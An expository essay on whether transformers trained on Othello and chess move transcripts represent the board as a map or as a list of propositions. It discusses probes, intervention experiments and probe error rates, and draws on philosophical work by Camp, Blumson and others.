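# Board representations in transformers trained on Othello and chess: maps or lists of propositions?

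## The games, the models and how their activations are read

A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models, takes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small transformers only on the written moves of Othello and chess games, then examined the numbers inside the networks as they process a game. They found that these numbers encode which squares are empty in the current position, what piece is on each of the others, and whose piece it is.

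Board games suit such work because the rules fix the true position after every move, so researchers can check claims about what the network represents against that position. How the network represents the position is harder to establish. The representation could be something like a map, whose parts relate to one another as the squares do, or a list of propositions, separate facts such as "D4 holds one of my discs" with no spatial order among them.

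### Othello and its transcripts

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from top to bottom. *Rules and notation*, the first chapter of a book on Othello, gives the starting position as black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5, with Black moving first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips all the discs in between, along every line the move closes. Black therefore has four possible opening moves, which the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* list as C4, D3, E6 and F5. A player who cannot flip any discs must pass, and a player who can must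 move. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

A transcript of an Othello game lists the squares in the order they were played. Suppose a game begins F5, F6, E6. Black's disc on F5 traps the white disc on E5 against the black one on D5 and turns it black. White's move to F6 turns it back to white, along the diagonal from D4, and Black's move to E6 turns it black again, along the column. The disc on E5 has changed colour on every move, though E5 never appears in the transcript. The occupied squares are the four in the centre plus those listed so far, but working out whose disc is on each one generally requires replaying the game.

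### Chess as text

Chess players also name squares by a letter and a number, and they commonly write moves in one of two ways. UCI notation, which chess programs use, gives the starting square and then the destination, so f1b5 moves a bishop from f1 to b5. A promotion adds a letter, so e7e8q turns a pawn into a queen (Walker and Lyons, 2026, *Chess-World-Model*). Standard algebraic notation, the usual one among human players, gives only the piece and the destination, so the same bishop move becomes Bb5. This is shorter but leaves out the starting square, so a reader of "Nf3" has to know already where the knights are.

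The full state of a chess game includes facts that the positions of the pieces don't show, such as whose turn it is and whether a king may still castle. Work on board representations mostly omits these and focuses on what stands on each square. A square can hold one of six kinds of white piece, one of six kinds of black piece, or nothing, which makes thirteen possibilities.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used UCI notation to test a transformer purely by its behaviour. They trained a 12-layer network on up to 200,000 games. They then gave it the start of an unseen game and the first half of the next move, say f1, and checked which square it ranked highest as the second half. If a bishop stands on f1, g1 is wrong whatever else is on the board. With the largest training set, the top-ranked square was a legal destination 97.7%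 of the time when the prompt ended with the square of the piece actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it ended with the square of another piece that could move. The second figure is probably lower because the training games contain only moves that players had a reason to make. These results show that the network's output depends on the position in roughly the right way, but not what inside the network is responsible, because Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine the activations.

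### The Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took that next step with Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise. Their network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It represents each move internally by a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc; the four centre squares are full from the start and need none. No token stands for a pass either, and none says who is moving. (Li and colleagues letter the rows instead of the columns and start from the mirror image of the usual position, so in their work the four openings are C5, D6, E3 and F4.)

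The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves because it has no strategy to imitate. When Li and colleagues tested the network on games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training.

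Memorizing whole games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The top prediction is a lenient measure, though, because a network can put its best guess on a legal square and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how likely the same model is to produce an illegal move when sampling from its predictions. The probability is low for most of the game and rises towards the end, to 7.1% at move 58. They also sort illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those on an empty square that trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. To avoid all three, a network needs to compute which squares are occupied, whose discs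 lie along each line and whose turn it is, which is nearly all the information in an Othello position.

Li and colleagues trained a second version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The two versions were trained on different amounts of data as well as different kinds, so the difference in their error rates does not show that training on strategic games works less well than training on random ones.

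None of these networks ever receives a picture or a grid. In Othello-GPT's input, the square A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58, and each word starts training with a random list of numbers attached to it. Nothing in the input shows that C4 lies directly below B4 (in Li and colleagues' lettering). Any spatial order in the trained network comes from patterns in how moves follow one another.

### The chess models

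Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games, and turned to chess, where the supply is practically unlimited. He trained two networks, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million, on 16 million games by human players on the website Lichess. The networks read each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, from a set of 32 characters and up to a limit of 1,023. A knight move such as Nf3 is therefore three tokens, N, f and 3, and the networks have to learn in training that these belong together.

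The 8-layer network makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8%. They also play with some skill, because they were trained on games played with some skill. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish 16, they scored 46% and 64% respectively. Karvonen compared a random sample of 100 of their games with the training data and found that, by the tenth turn, every one differed from all the recorded games. The chess models are a useful second case because they differ from Othello-GPT in the game, the notation and the human origin of the data, but like Othello-GPT they never receive the board as input.

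### Layers, attention and activation vectors

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes how Othello-GPT works in terms that also fit the chess models. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token, and each layer then adds to that list in two steps. First, each of the layer's eight attention heads assigns weights to the current point in the sequence and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of the information it finds there. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the list at each point separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the list at the latest move into 60 scores, which become the probabilities for the next move.

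An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point in the sequence and one layer. After 20 moves of Othello, a network with 8 layers has produced 20 × 8 = 160 vectors, each 512 numbers long in this case. Information flows only upwards through the layers and forwards through the game, so the vectors at move 20 can reflect only the first 20 moves.

A person who replays a transcript keeps one board and changes it after each move. Recurrent networks similarly carry a summary of the past and update it with each new token. A transformer instead starts again at each move, from that move's token, and has to assemble the position from the earlier moves within its 8 layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer could apply the changes one after another only if it had as many layers as a game has moves, about 60.

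Partial results do pass from move to move, so "starts again" needs some qualification. Attention at layer 5 draws on what layer 4 computed at earlier moves, not just on the tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows that training can directly favour computing something at one position in the sequence that only becomes useful at a later one. But the completed board at move 19 exists only in the upper layers, so the lower layers cannot use it as the starting point for move 20.

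### Probes

An activation vector is 512 unlabeled numbers. To find out whether it contains the state of a square, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, after the model has been trained. They run many games through the model, save the activation vectors and use an ordinary program to compute the true board for each. The probe then learns to predict the square's state from the vector, while the model's weights stay fixed.

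A linear probe does this with weighted sums. It has one list of weights for each state a square can be in. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the products, and takes the state with the highest total. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that an activation vector had three numbers instead of 512, and that after some move it was (2, −1, 1). Let the weights that a probe has learned for the square C4 be:

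| State of C4 | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| mine | (1, −1, 1) | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| theirs | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 |
| empty | (0, 0, −1) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The probe predicts "mine". The softmax function converts the sums into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each sum and dividing each result by the total of the results. The probability of "mine" is about 99%. The whole probe is softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation vector and *W* is the table of weights.

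Each row of a linear probe's weights is also a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, called a square-state direction. The further a vector extends along the direction for C4 being empty, for example, the higher that state scores. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count 64 × 3 = 192 of these directions for an Othello board. Researchers choose how to label the discs. Absolute encoding labels a disc black or white regardless of whose turn it is, while player-relative encoding labels it mine or theirs, so the labels swap each turn. With player-relative labels, linear probes classify about 99% of squares correctly.

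A nonlinear probe computes several weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. It can detect combinations that a single weighted sum misses, but its results are harder to interpret. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which preserves some trace of the moves but has learned nothing, and compare the scores. Another is to use a simple probe. The colour of a disc is not a weighted sum of the moves played, as the three flips of E5 suggest, so a linear probe that predicts it correctly must be relying on computation the network has already done.

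### Interventions

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the activations while the model runs and see how its predicted moves change.

With a linear probe, the change can be an addition. In the example above, adding twice the "theirs" weights to the activation vector changes it from (2, −1, 1) to (0, 1, 3). The three sums are now 2 for "mine", 4 for "theirs" and −3 for "empty", so the probe's output for C4 is an opposing disc, although the transcript has not changed. If the model relies on this part of its activations, its predictions should switch to the moves that would be legal with C4 flipped. Researchers score the result by counting the squares the model wrongly treats as legal and those it wrongly leaves out.

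Because Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes, they had no single direction to add. Instead, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from a chosen one upwards, because later layers otherwise drew on the unedited vectors at earlier moves and partly restored the old position. In chess, Karvonen deletes a piece by subtracting its direction, such as the one for "my pawn on c2", and checks whether the network's next moves are legal on a board without that piece. In both games the predictions mostly follow the edited board.

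Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) retells the Othello work for general readers as a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves of its own. On the windowsill, the players find birdseed laid out in a grid that matches their game. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing and rearranging them to an intervention.

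The seeds in the story lie in a grid, but neither method by itself shows that a network arranges its information about the board that way. Sixty-four probes give sixty-four separate outputs, and the researcher prints them as an eight-by-eight square. The probes could give the same outputs, and respond to the same edits, even if the network's information about the squares had no spatial arrangement. Researchers can therefore recover the position without knowing in what form the network represents it.

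## What would make a board representation a map or a list of propositions

A written description of a village and a street plan of it can contain the same information, but people read them differently and make different mistakes with them. Philosophers call this a difference in format. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that format depends on how marks work within a larger system: how users read and change them, what other representations the system can produce, and how changing one part affects what the whole represents. A physical description of the marks and an inventory of the information they carry are not enough to identify the format, and accurate probes provide only the inventory.

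Camp asks whether maps have the internal structure of sentences, and that is also the useful question to ask about Othello-GPT. Asking only whether a representation has propositional content would be trivial in one sense of the term. Some philosophers take a proposition to be a set of ways the world could be, and in that sense everything that can be true or false has propositional content, including a map.

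### Thinking in sentences

According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. William of Ockham gave the first systematic version in about 1323, and Jerry Fodor revived the idea in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* identifies two core claims, that thinking is a causal sequence of mental representations and that complex representations are built from simpler ones, with meanings that depend on what the parts mean and how they are combined. Most proponents also believe that some mental representations contain equivalents of "not", "or", "if" and "all".

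Fodor's best-known argument is that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because the two thoughts reuse the same parts. Board games give a similar reason to expect a network's representations to have parts. Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board can be mine, theirs or empty, which gives 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, combinations. Most of them never arise in play, but those that do are still far too many for a network to have a separate, unstructured code for each.

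In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) lists the minimum requirements for a language-like system: parts that act as subjects and predicates, a way to combine them into simple sentences, and a way to combine simple sentences into complex ones. For Othello, 64 names for squares and three predicates give 192 simple sentences. Joining 64 of these with "and", one for each square, describes the whole board.

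Camp lists four features that the main theories of propositional structure share. The combining operation takes a few separate elements at a time, works on almost any kind of element, treats the elements unequally (a predicate applies to a name, not the reverse), and can apply again to its own results. Placing a mark on a map lacks the second feature, because it can only mean that something is at a certain place. Camp counts this against the view that marks are predicates. But a code that combines three states with 64 squares is just as restricted whether it is a list or a map, so her argument does not help to tell the two apart in Othello-GPT.

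### Maps as a rival, or as another notation

Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and several later philosophers developed the comparison into a rival to the language of thought hypothesis. In psychology, Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate with cognitive maps, which are mental representations of the layout of their surroundings. Many philosophers are convinced that thought must be language-like in some important sense, and Camp (2007), in *Thinking with Maps*, asks whether it could occur in maps.

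The two most developed theories of how maps represent make them look rather like sentences. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi (1999), whose theory Camp sets out in detail, compare a map's regions to names and its colours to predicates. A function assigns each map region a region of the world, so that map regions touch or contain one another exactly when the corresponding regions of the world do. All the regions of one colour form a layer. A layer is true if every region it colours has the property the colour stands for and the rest of the mapped area lacks it, and the map is true if all its layers are. On an Othello board, we could colour the squares with my discs red and those with my opponent's discs blue. The red layer would be true if every red square held one of my discs and no other square did.

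Pratt (1993) stays closer to ordinary language. In his theory, which Camp also describes, a map is a collection of pairs, each made up of a symbol and a location. My disc on C4 becomes ⟨mine, (3, 4)⟩, since C4 is in the third column and the fourth row. A pair is true if what the symbol stands for is at the location the coordinates stand for. A map is true if all its pairs are true and it omits nothing of the kinds it marks.

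Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* that maps are no real alternative to a language of thought. Like sentences, maps have parts that can recur elsewhere, as the map of Sydney does in the maps of New South Wales, Australia and the world. Some maps also use rules that apply repeatedly to their own results. Just as repeating "the father of" gives names for any number of Annette's ancestors, the rule that each contour line is a fixed interval above or below the next gives the heights of any number of nested lines.

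Blumson accepts that maps resemble what they represent and that sentences generally do not. He thinks this resemblance explains why people use maps but does not affect how maps are put together. He compares maps to quotation, in which words stand for themselves. The rules of quotation would be the same whether people understood it through resemblance or learned it as a convention.

Camp grants, in this view's favour, that both theories get the truth-conditions of simple maps largely right and that a common code would make it easier to combine information from maps with information in other forms. If Blumson is right, a map of the board would be a set of propositions in an unusual notation, so finding one inside a network would matter less than it might seem.

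### One row of squares in both forms

Suppose that it is my turn, that C4 holds one of my discs, that D4 and E4 hold my opponent's, and that F4 is empty. I can play at F4, because a disc there would trap D4 and E4 against C4. As a list, the position on these squares is:

- C4 is mine.
- D4 is theirs.
- E4 is theirs.
- F4 is empty.

To conclude from these four sentences and the rules of Othello that F4 is legal, one also needs the premises that E4 is next to F4, that D4 is next to E4 in the same direction, and that C4 is next to D4 in that direction too. Human readers may not notice that these premises are missing, because they can work out the layout from the squares' names. If the squares were named Rome, Lima, Oslo and Cairo, the list would contain the same four facts (Rome is mine, Lima and Oslo are theirs, Cairo is empty), but nobody could tell whether Cairo was a legal move without being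 told which squares lie in line. The board has 210 pairs of neighbouring squares. A system that used a list would need the facts about these pairs in some form, though it could store them once and apply them to every position.

As a map, the same position is:

| C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | theirs | theirs | empty |

A reader of a map still needs the rule about trapping discs, but not the premises about neighbours. The reader can start at F4 and move left over the opposing discs to one of mine, even without the labels at the top. Placing the marks also displays relations that a reader would have to infer from a list, which writers on diagrams call a free ride.

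Camp bases her case against Pratt on this contrast. In his theory, no pair represents the fact that (4, 4) lies beside (3, 4). That fact is a background condition on how the coordinates work, and any other way of recording the pairs would do equally well if it respected that condition. Camp thinks a real map represents such relations directly, because its marks stand in those relations to each other. She quotes Michael Rescorla's remark that a map's geometry is "not just another element to be listed alongside its markers and coordinates".

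Camp objects to Casati and Varzi that if a map is merely a conjunction of its layers, it should make no difference whether they are on one sheet or two. But if my discs are on one sheet and my opponent's are on another, neither sheet shows that F4 is legal. Someone has to lay one over the other, which does more than assert that both are true. Casati and Varzi could reply that separate sheets break their requirement that touching regions in the world have touching counterparts on the map. Camp agrees, but says that they are then relying on spatial arrangement as well as conjunction.

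Camp considers what happens when the information changes, so that "directly" doesn't just mean "easily for people who can see". Suppose that White's bishop moves from f1 to b5 while the king stays on e1. On a diagram, moving one mark changes the bishop's distance and direction from every other piece at once. No diagram could show the bishop on b5 and still next to the king on e1. But if a set of sentences included "the bishop is next to the king", that sentence would stay until something removed it, and every sentence in the set would still be well formed.

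A defender of lists can reply that a list recording only where each piece stands contains no sentence about the bishop and the king that could go out of date. Whatever uses the list can work out the relation when it needs it. This seems right. The difference is then that with a list, something has to infer relations among squares from separate facts and a stock of premises, while a map represents them by the relations among its marks.

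For neural networks, Camp's test is more useful than Blumson's appeal to resemblance. Blumson says that maps are handier than lists of coordinates because people can see the resemblance. No one inside the network looks at its activation vectors, so an arrangement would matter there if it changed how later computation worked, but not if it only helped a viewer see a resemblance.

### Four questions for an activation vector

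Applied to a network, these arguments lead to four questions.

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Parts | Do the same elements for squares and for states recur from one position to the next? |
| Arrangement | Do relations among the elements for squares mirror relations on the board, or would arbitrary names do as well? |
| Content | Can the representation leave a square open, deny that it is in some state, or mark an absence? |
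| Use | Does later computation exploit the arrangement? |

#### Parts

A network could represent D4 with an element that is the same whether D4 is mine, theirs or empty, and "mine" with an element that is the same on every square. It could also have 192 codes with nothing in common, one for each combination of square and state. Blumson distinguishes such cases with a method borrowed from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In one example, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows what the twenty words mean, and another has learned the hundred sentences one by one. Both understand the same sentences, but they would gain or lose them in different groups. If the first speaker forgets a name, they lose the ten sentences that contain it, while the second can forget any sentence and keep the rest. An Othello network could likewise use 192 separate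 items or 64 + 3 = 67 reusable ones, as in a tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for the square with a vector for its state.

Maps and lists both have reusable parts, so finding such parts would show only that the representation is built from components. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson thought that maps, unlike lists, have no preferred set of smallest pieces, just as a picture can be cut into many different jigsaw puzzles. Fodor distinguished sentences from what he called iconic representations, such as pictures, in a similar way. "John ran" is a genuine constituent of "John ran and Mary jumped", and "ran and Mary" is not, whereas any piece of a picture depicts part of the scene. But this difference disappears for Othello, because even on paper the board divides into 64 squares, and half a square has no state of its own. The board resembles a seating chart, which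 Camp counts as a simple map. Finding 64 discrete elements in a network is therefore no evidence against a map.

#### Arrangement

Two structures correspond when relations in one match relations in the other. Suppose *f* assigns an internal element to each square. A relation R on the board, such as "is the right-hand neighbour of", matches a relation R* among the elements if, for all squares *a* and *b*, R(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when R*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) does. On a paper map, R* is also a spatial relation. The names of squares in a list of propositions need not be related in this way.

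It is tempting to think that the form of the activations already answers this question. Suppose that the part of an activation vector that carries the board is a sum of 64 vectors, one for each square:

*x* = *v*(C4, mine) + *v*(D4, theirs) + *v*(E4, theirs) + *v*(F4, empty) + 60 others

The equation fits a list, an array and a map equally well. A reader can treat each term as a simple proposition and each plus sign as "and". A reader can also treat each term as a cell in an array, with an address and a value, or as a mark at one of 64 places on a map. The terms can come in any order, and the sum does not specify which squares are neighbours.

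Being able to read and edit individual squares would not show whether a board representation is a map or a list of propositions. A researcher could shuffle the vectors among the squares, giving D4's vectors to H8 and so on across the board. After retraining the probes and adjusting the later layers to match, the researcher could read and change every square exactly as before.

Whether a board representation is a map or a list must depend on how its vectors relate to one another and on what later layers do with them. In a 512-dimensional space, all 192 square-state directions can be at right angles to one another. If they were, and each vector had length 1, any two would be √2 apart, and E4 would be no closer to its neighbour F4 than to the corner A8. The distances would not reflect the board's layout, so in that respect the vectors would be arbitrary labels. If instead the vectors for neighbouring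 squares were consistently closer together, or the step from C4 to D4 were the same as the step from D4 to E4, their arrangement would mirror part of the board's layout.

Camp allows that a computer or a brain could contain a map without anything laid out like the territory. The system must have the function of representing a spatial domain, and its elements must be related so that operations on them automatically produce matching changes in what it represents. For example, a program might store a board as 64 numbered cells, row by row. The square to the right is then one number up, except at the edge, and the square below is eight numbers up. If the program moves between squares by adding ones and eights, the numbering works as a map, even if the cells for two neighbouring squares are at opposite ends of a memory chip.

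#### Content

Sentences and maps also seem to treat omissions differently. On a map that shows mountains in grey, a gap between two grey patches seems to mean there are no mountains there. A predicate does not work like this, because whether "Portugal is mountainous" is true depends only on Portugal. Rescorla (2009) concluded that colouring a region is not the same as applying a predicate to a name.

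Blumson replies that the gap only suggests that there are no mountains, as a helpful speaker's silence can. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other will infer that Spain is not, although the speaker hasn't said so. Rescorla had anticipated this reply by imagining a second copy of the map with everything that is not grey cut out. Readers infer nothing from the holes, yet if blank areas contribute nothing to a map's truth-conditions, both copies have the same truth-conditions. Blumson answers that the uncut map at least represents the area between the grey parts, and that this is enough to explain why readers draw a conclusion only from that copy.

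Camp is less sure that blank areas have a fixed meaning. A sketch of the way to a party might show a petrol station next to a McDonald's to mark a left turn, but guests wouldn't infer that the route has no other petrol stations.

An Othello representation could mark empty squares or leave them blank, and John Kulvicki (2015) proposed a theory that covers both. As Camp explains it, marks come in families whose members exclude one another, such as blue for water and green for land, and having no mark from a family also counts as a value. Mine, theirs and empty form such a family. A linear probe has separate weights for "empty" because researchers gave it three labels, and the softmax function makes its three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network does. The network itself may not treat the states as exclusive. A list can contain both "C4 is mine" and "C4 is theirs" and merely be inconsistent,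 while an ordinary board diagram has room for only one disc on C4. A sum of vectors is more like the list in this respect, because both directions can be added.

Maps and lists of propositions differ more clearly in how they handle negation and disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map does not seem to be a map, nor does the disjunction of two maps. Mapmakers can partly express these with special marks, such as stripes for alternatives, but Camp points out that the effect then comes from what the marks mean, not from how they combine. She adds that a map cannot show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. Similarly, a board diagram cannot show that a player has a disc somewhere in row 4 without showing which square it is on.

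Othello offers one case where the difference between a map and a list of propositions might matter. Suppose that the lower layers of a network have not yet determined whether the last move flipped the discs on D4 and E4. The two discs lie on the same line, so either both flipped or neither did. A language with "or" can express that. A map could mark both squares as undecided, for example with striped discs, but this would not show that the two discs had to match. If a network kept track of such links, its representation would be hard to describe as an ordinary map. Little would follow if it did not, because the transcript completely determines the position, and the network has no need to leave anything undecided by the upper layers.

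#### Use

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Working out the word would not mean that the pond represented it. The same problem arises for the arrangement of the squares' vectors. Othello discs flip in runs, so neighbouring squares often change together, and training might make their vectors similar for that reason alone, even if no later layer uses the similarity.

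Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw on a theory by Nicholas Shea (2018). On Shea's account, a structural correspondence gives internal states their content only if the system exploits it, meaning that its success at the task depends on the correspondence. Without this condition, almost anything would count as a representation, because structural correspondences are easy to find.

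If each square is assigned a vector, and none of the 64 vectors is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a matrix that turns C4's vector into D4's, D4's into E4's, and so on across every row, with zero beyond the edge. This is true even of vectors chosen at random, so finding such a matrix shows nothing about the network. It would be significant if the network's own weights did the equivalent of applying that matrix to step from square to square.

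A network could also find legal moves without working through any steps. It might have one rule that F4 is legal if F4 is empty, E4 and D4 are theirs and C4 is mine, and a separate rule for every other case. There are 960 such patterns, counting each square where a player can place a disc, each of the eight directions and each possible length of the trapped run. A network with 25 million parameters has room for them all. The rules would identify the legal squares however the vectors were arranged, and the missing premises about neighbours would be implicit in the weights.

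That would still be a list, even if no activation contained a premise such as "E4 is next to F4". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the language of thought distinguish representations from the rules for manipulating them, and a system can have rules built into it without representing them. Failing to find facts about neighbours in the activations is therefore no evidence for a map. Better evidence would be a single procedure that worked from any square and could recognise the pattern "mine, theirs, theirs, empty" wherever it occurred. So would an experiment in which disturbing the arrangement of the square vectors, and not just the state of one square, caused the corresponding mistakes about which squares lie in line.

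### How philosophers have described Othello-GPT

The parable of the crow, in Kenneth Li's article for The Gradient, assumes that the crow has a map. The crow's grid contains two kinds of seed and presumably gaps for empty squares. After each move, the crow nudges another seed into place, then looks over the parts of the grid that might determine which moves are legal. The seeds are therefore reusable parts, their arrangement mirrors the board, and the crow uses that arrangement.

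The probes and interventions that the parable is meant to illustrate do not show that the representation is a map, because they could also succeed with a list. Suppose the crow instead kept a list in the form of 64 labelled jars, arranged in no particular order on the windowsill, each empty or holding one kind of seed. Someone who knew the labels could read the position from the jars. Swapping the seeds in one jar would change the crow's next move, provided the crow had learned which jars to check for each square.

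In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner come closer than most philosophers to calling Othello-GPT's representation a map. They define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and affects its behaviour. They write that Othello-GPT appears to be a paradigm case, and that its success depends on the match between "its internal map and the board". They cite the linear probes and the interventions as evidence.

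These results support the claim about behaviour better than the claim about structure. When flipping one disc changes which moves the network predicts, the network must be combining that square with others on the same lines. But a network with arbitrary square vectors and 960 separate rules would respond in the same way. The interventions therefore show that the network's computation follows the layout of the board, but not whether it does so by using relations among the square vectors.

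Millière and Buckner themselves mention two stricter standards that Othello-GPT may not meet. One is global coherence, which is in doubt because other researchers have found that the network relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules. The other is planning by trying out possible futures, for which they know of no evidence. This second standard is demanding for a network trained on random legal moves, since that training does not reward looking ahead.

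In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. They use Othello-GPT to illustrate the first two, that internal states carry information about the world and that they cause behaviour. They take the success of the interventions as evidence against the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board state. They have doubts about Othello-GPT on a third condition, that the representations take part in something like ordinary reasoning, because the rules of Othello are much like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, and following them may not require a model of how the physical world works.

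A fourth condition is that the structure of the representations mirrors the structure of what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to a map, and discuss experiments on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, rather than on Othello models. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it examples of how to name the 1's position. After examples from only some directions, such as north and east, it could also name positions to the south and west. It could still do this when the experimenters rotated the whole naming scheme. This suggests that GPT-3's concepts of direction are related to one another in roughly the right way, but it is a result about behaviour and doesn't directly show how another network encodes the squares D4 and E4.

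Other descriptions sound more like lists of propositions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of understanding that language models might have. One is connecting internal features into specific facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track as the facts change. An Othello position would easily fit this description, with squares in place of people and their states in place of professions.

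It is also natural to say that the network believes D4 holds an opposing disc. Li writes of the board in the "model's mind", though he declines to say whether the crow in his thought experiment understands what it hears. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think that representations are not enough for belief, which also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

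Saying that a network has beliefs does not settle whether its board representation is a map or a list of propositions. Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful for predicting how the program would play. The program explicitly represented positions on the board, but it contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early". A belief can therefore be truly ascribed to a system that may have no stored sentence corresponding to it. Philosophers who follow Ramsey take beliefs to be maps, so on their view even a network that believed D4 held an opposing disc might have that belief as part of a map.

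## What decoding each square shows

Low probe error rates show that the board can be read from a network's activation vectors, and roughly where in the network it appears. They are much weaker evidence about whether the network represents the board as a map or as a list of propositions.

### Error rates in Othello

Li and colleagues used absolute encoding, so each of their probes classified a square as black, white or empty. They trained the probes on four-fifths of their data and tested them on the rest. At an average point in a game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time.

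Their linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the error rate of their nonlinear probes fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained another network of the same size and gave linear probes player-relative labels, which brought the error rate down to 0.5%.

| Error rate (%) after layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty, untrained network (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) |
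|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 25.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 26.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 26.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 26.4 | 0.5 |

Probes on an untrained network are wrong only 26% of the time, which suggests that random weights preserve mainly information about which squares are occupied. A square is occupied if it has appeared in the transcript or is one of the four in the centre, and a weighted sum of the moves can capture this. A probe that always identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on half of the 53% of squares that are occupied, or about 26%. The fall from 26% to 1.7% with training is therefore mostly an improvement in identifying colours.

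Nonlinear probes decoded the board less accurately from the network trained on championship games, with an error rate of 9.4% at the best layer.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, the smallest with one layer and one attention head. About 95% of the moves it predicted were legal. Linear probes on the first layer got roughly 90% of squares right in both one-layer and deeper networks. But when they edited the board representation in one-layer networks, the predictions did not follow the edit, so a probe can evidently decode a board that the network does not use.

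### How much the moves give away

An untrained network is a weak baseline, because one can guess the board quite well without simulating any captures. Garg (2026) measured how well in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on three summaries of the moves, without using Othello-GPT. The first summary contains only the move number and the square's position. The second adds which player, if either, played there in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds which player, if either, has ever played there and how long ago, so it amounts to the board as it would be if discs never flipped.

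Accuracy rises from 62% with the first summary to 66% with the second and about 80% with the third. With the third summary, the classifier correctly identifies about 65% of the occupied squares and nearly all the empty ones.

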